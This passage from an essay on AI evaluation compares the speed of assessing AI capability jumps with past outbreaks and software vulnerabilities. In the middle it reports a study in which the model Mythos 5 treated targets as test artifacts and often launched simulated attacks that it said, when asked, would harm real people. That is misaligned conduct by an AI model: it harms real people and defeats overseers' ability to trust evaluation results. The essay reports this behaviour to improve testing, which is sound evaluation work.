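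Some work on the subject continued despite the pause. On September 28, AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra's behavior in simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Simulations are safer, but they are easier for a model to recognize and leave out some of the tools and targets a real attacker would have. Better containment reduces this conflict between safety and realism but does not remove it.

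A model's belief that it is in a simulation can make testing dangerous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar behavior in other companies' models and advised testers to count such attacks as evidence of misalignment even when the model believes nothing is real.

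### What testers can do more easily with AI

Järviniemi and colleagues could rerun the same situation, changing one detail at a time. Epidemiologists cannot rerun Gauteng's outbreak with a less immune population to find out how much of Omicron's mildness came from the virus itself. A model's answers vary from run to run, but testers can give each copy the same starting point. If they keep older models, they can also run new tests on them and directly measure how their results differ from the new model's.

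Testers can also run many copies of a model at once, whereas epidemiologists studying Omicron's severity had to wait for more people to fall ill. Ten attempts gave only a rough idea of Mythos Preview's success rate. Estimating a rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take about 320 attempts. At $10 each, these would cost $3,200, and with enough computing power all 320 would take little longer than the slowest one.

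More runs reduce the effect of chance but don't fix a poor test. Three hundred attempts on one simulated network give a precise success rate for that network, but they don't show what the rate would be on a better-defended one. Any mistake in the instructions also affects all 300 attempts.

It is easier to tell how widely a closed model is used than how far Omicron had spread or where Log4j was installed, because the developer can see who uses the model. The developer can also cut users off, and Apache could do neither with Log4j. The developer's records are imperfect, though, as the reported unauthorized use of Mythos Preview suggests.

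Having tests ready and earlier results to compare with saves time in both fields. The six questions also need separate scores in both, because testers may measure a model's hacking ability in days and still have no idea how the developer achieved it or what the next version will do.

### Slow cases and the problem of selection

Omicron and Heartbleed are well known partly because experts worked out so much so quickly. A list of such cases makes fast assessment look more common than it is. Including Log4Shell and Fukushima partly corrects for this, since important questions about both stayed open for months, but nobody has drawn a random sample of novel threats. Even if experts had quickly characterized four out of seven randomly chosen threats, the true share of novel threats they characterize quickly could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

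Experts took much longer to agree on how COVID-19 spreads. In March 2020, WHO told the public that the disease was not airborne. In July, more than 200 scientists supported an appeal against this view. Until the end of April 2021, WHO did not clearly acknowledge in its public guidance on transmission that the virus could travel more than a meter through the air in poorly ventilated or crowded rooms. By then researchers had studied the disease for more than a year and had millions of cases to learn from. Many had started from the belief that respiratory infections spread mainly through large droplets that soon fall to the ground, and they wanted strong evidence before abandoning it.

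AI testers have also held on to assumptions that used to be true. Larger computing budgets had rarely changed older models' results, so most evaluations kept budgets low. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this was no longer a safe assumption for models released from about November 2025. Similarly, giving earlier models internet access during hacking tests had seemed an acceptable risk. More experts or faster tests would not necessarily have corrected either assumption, because someone first had to think to question it.

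The SolarWinds attackers were actively hiding. They planted a backdoor in updates to widely used network management software, which customers began installing in March 2020. Nobody outside the operation recognized it until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. SolarWinds soon estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected update, but the attackers had gone on to break into far fewer. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

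The SolarWinds intrusion may be the best guide to a capability jump that a developer conceals or fails to notice. It went unnoticed for nine months, and experts then needed about two more to measure its reach. The three AI cases offer no evidence of how long such a jump would take to discover, because Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot announced their models themselves.
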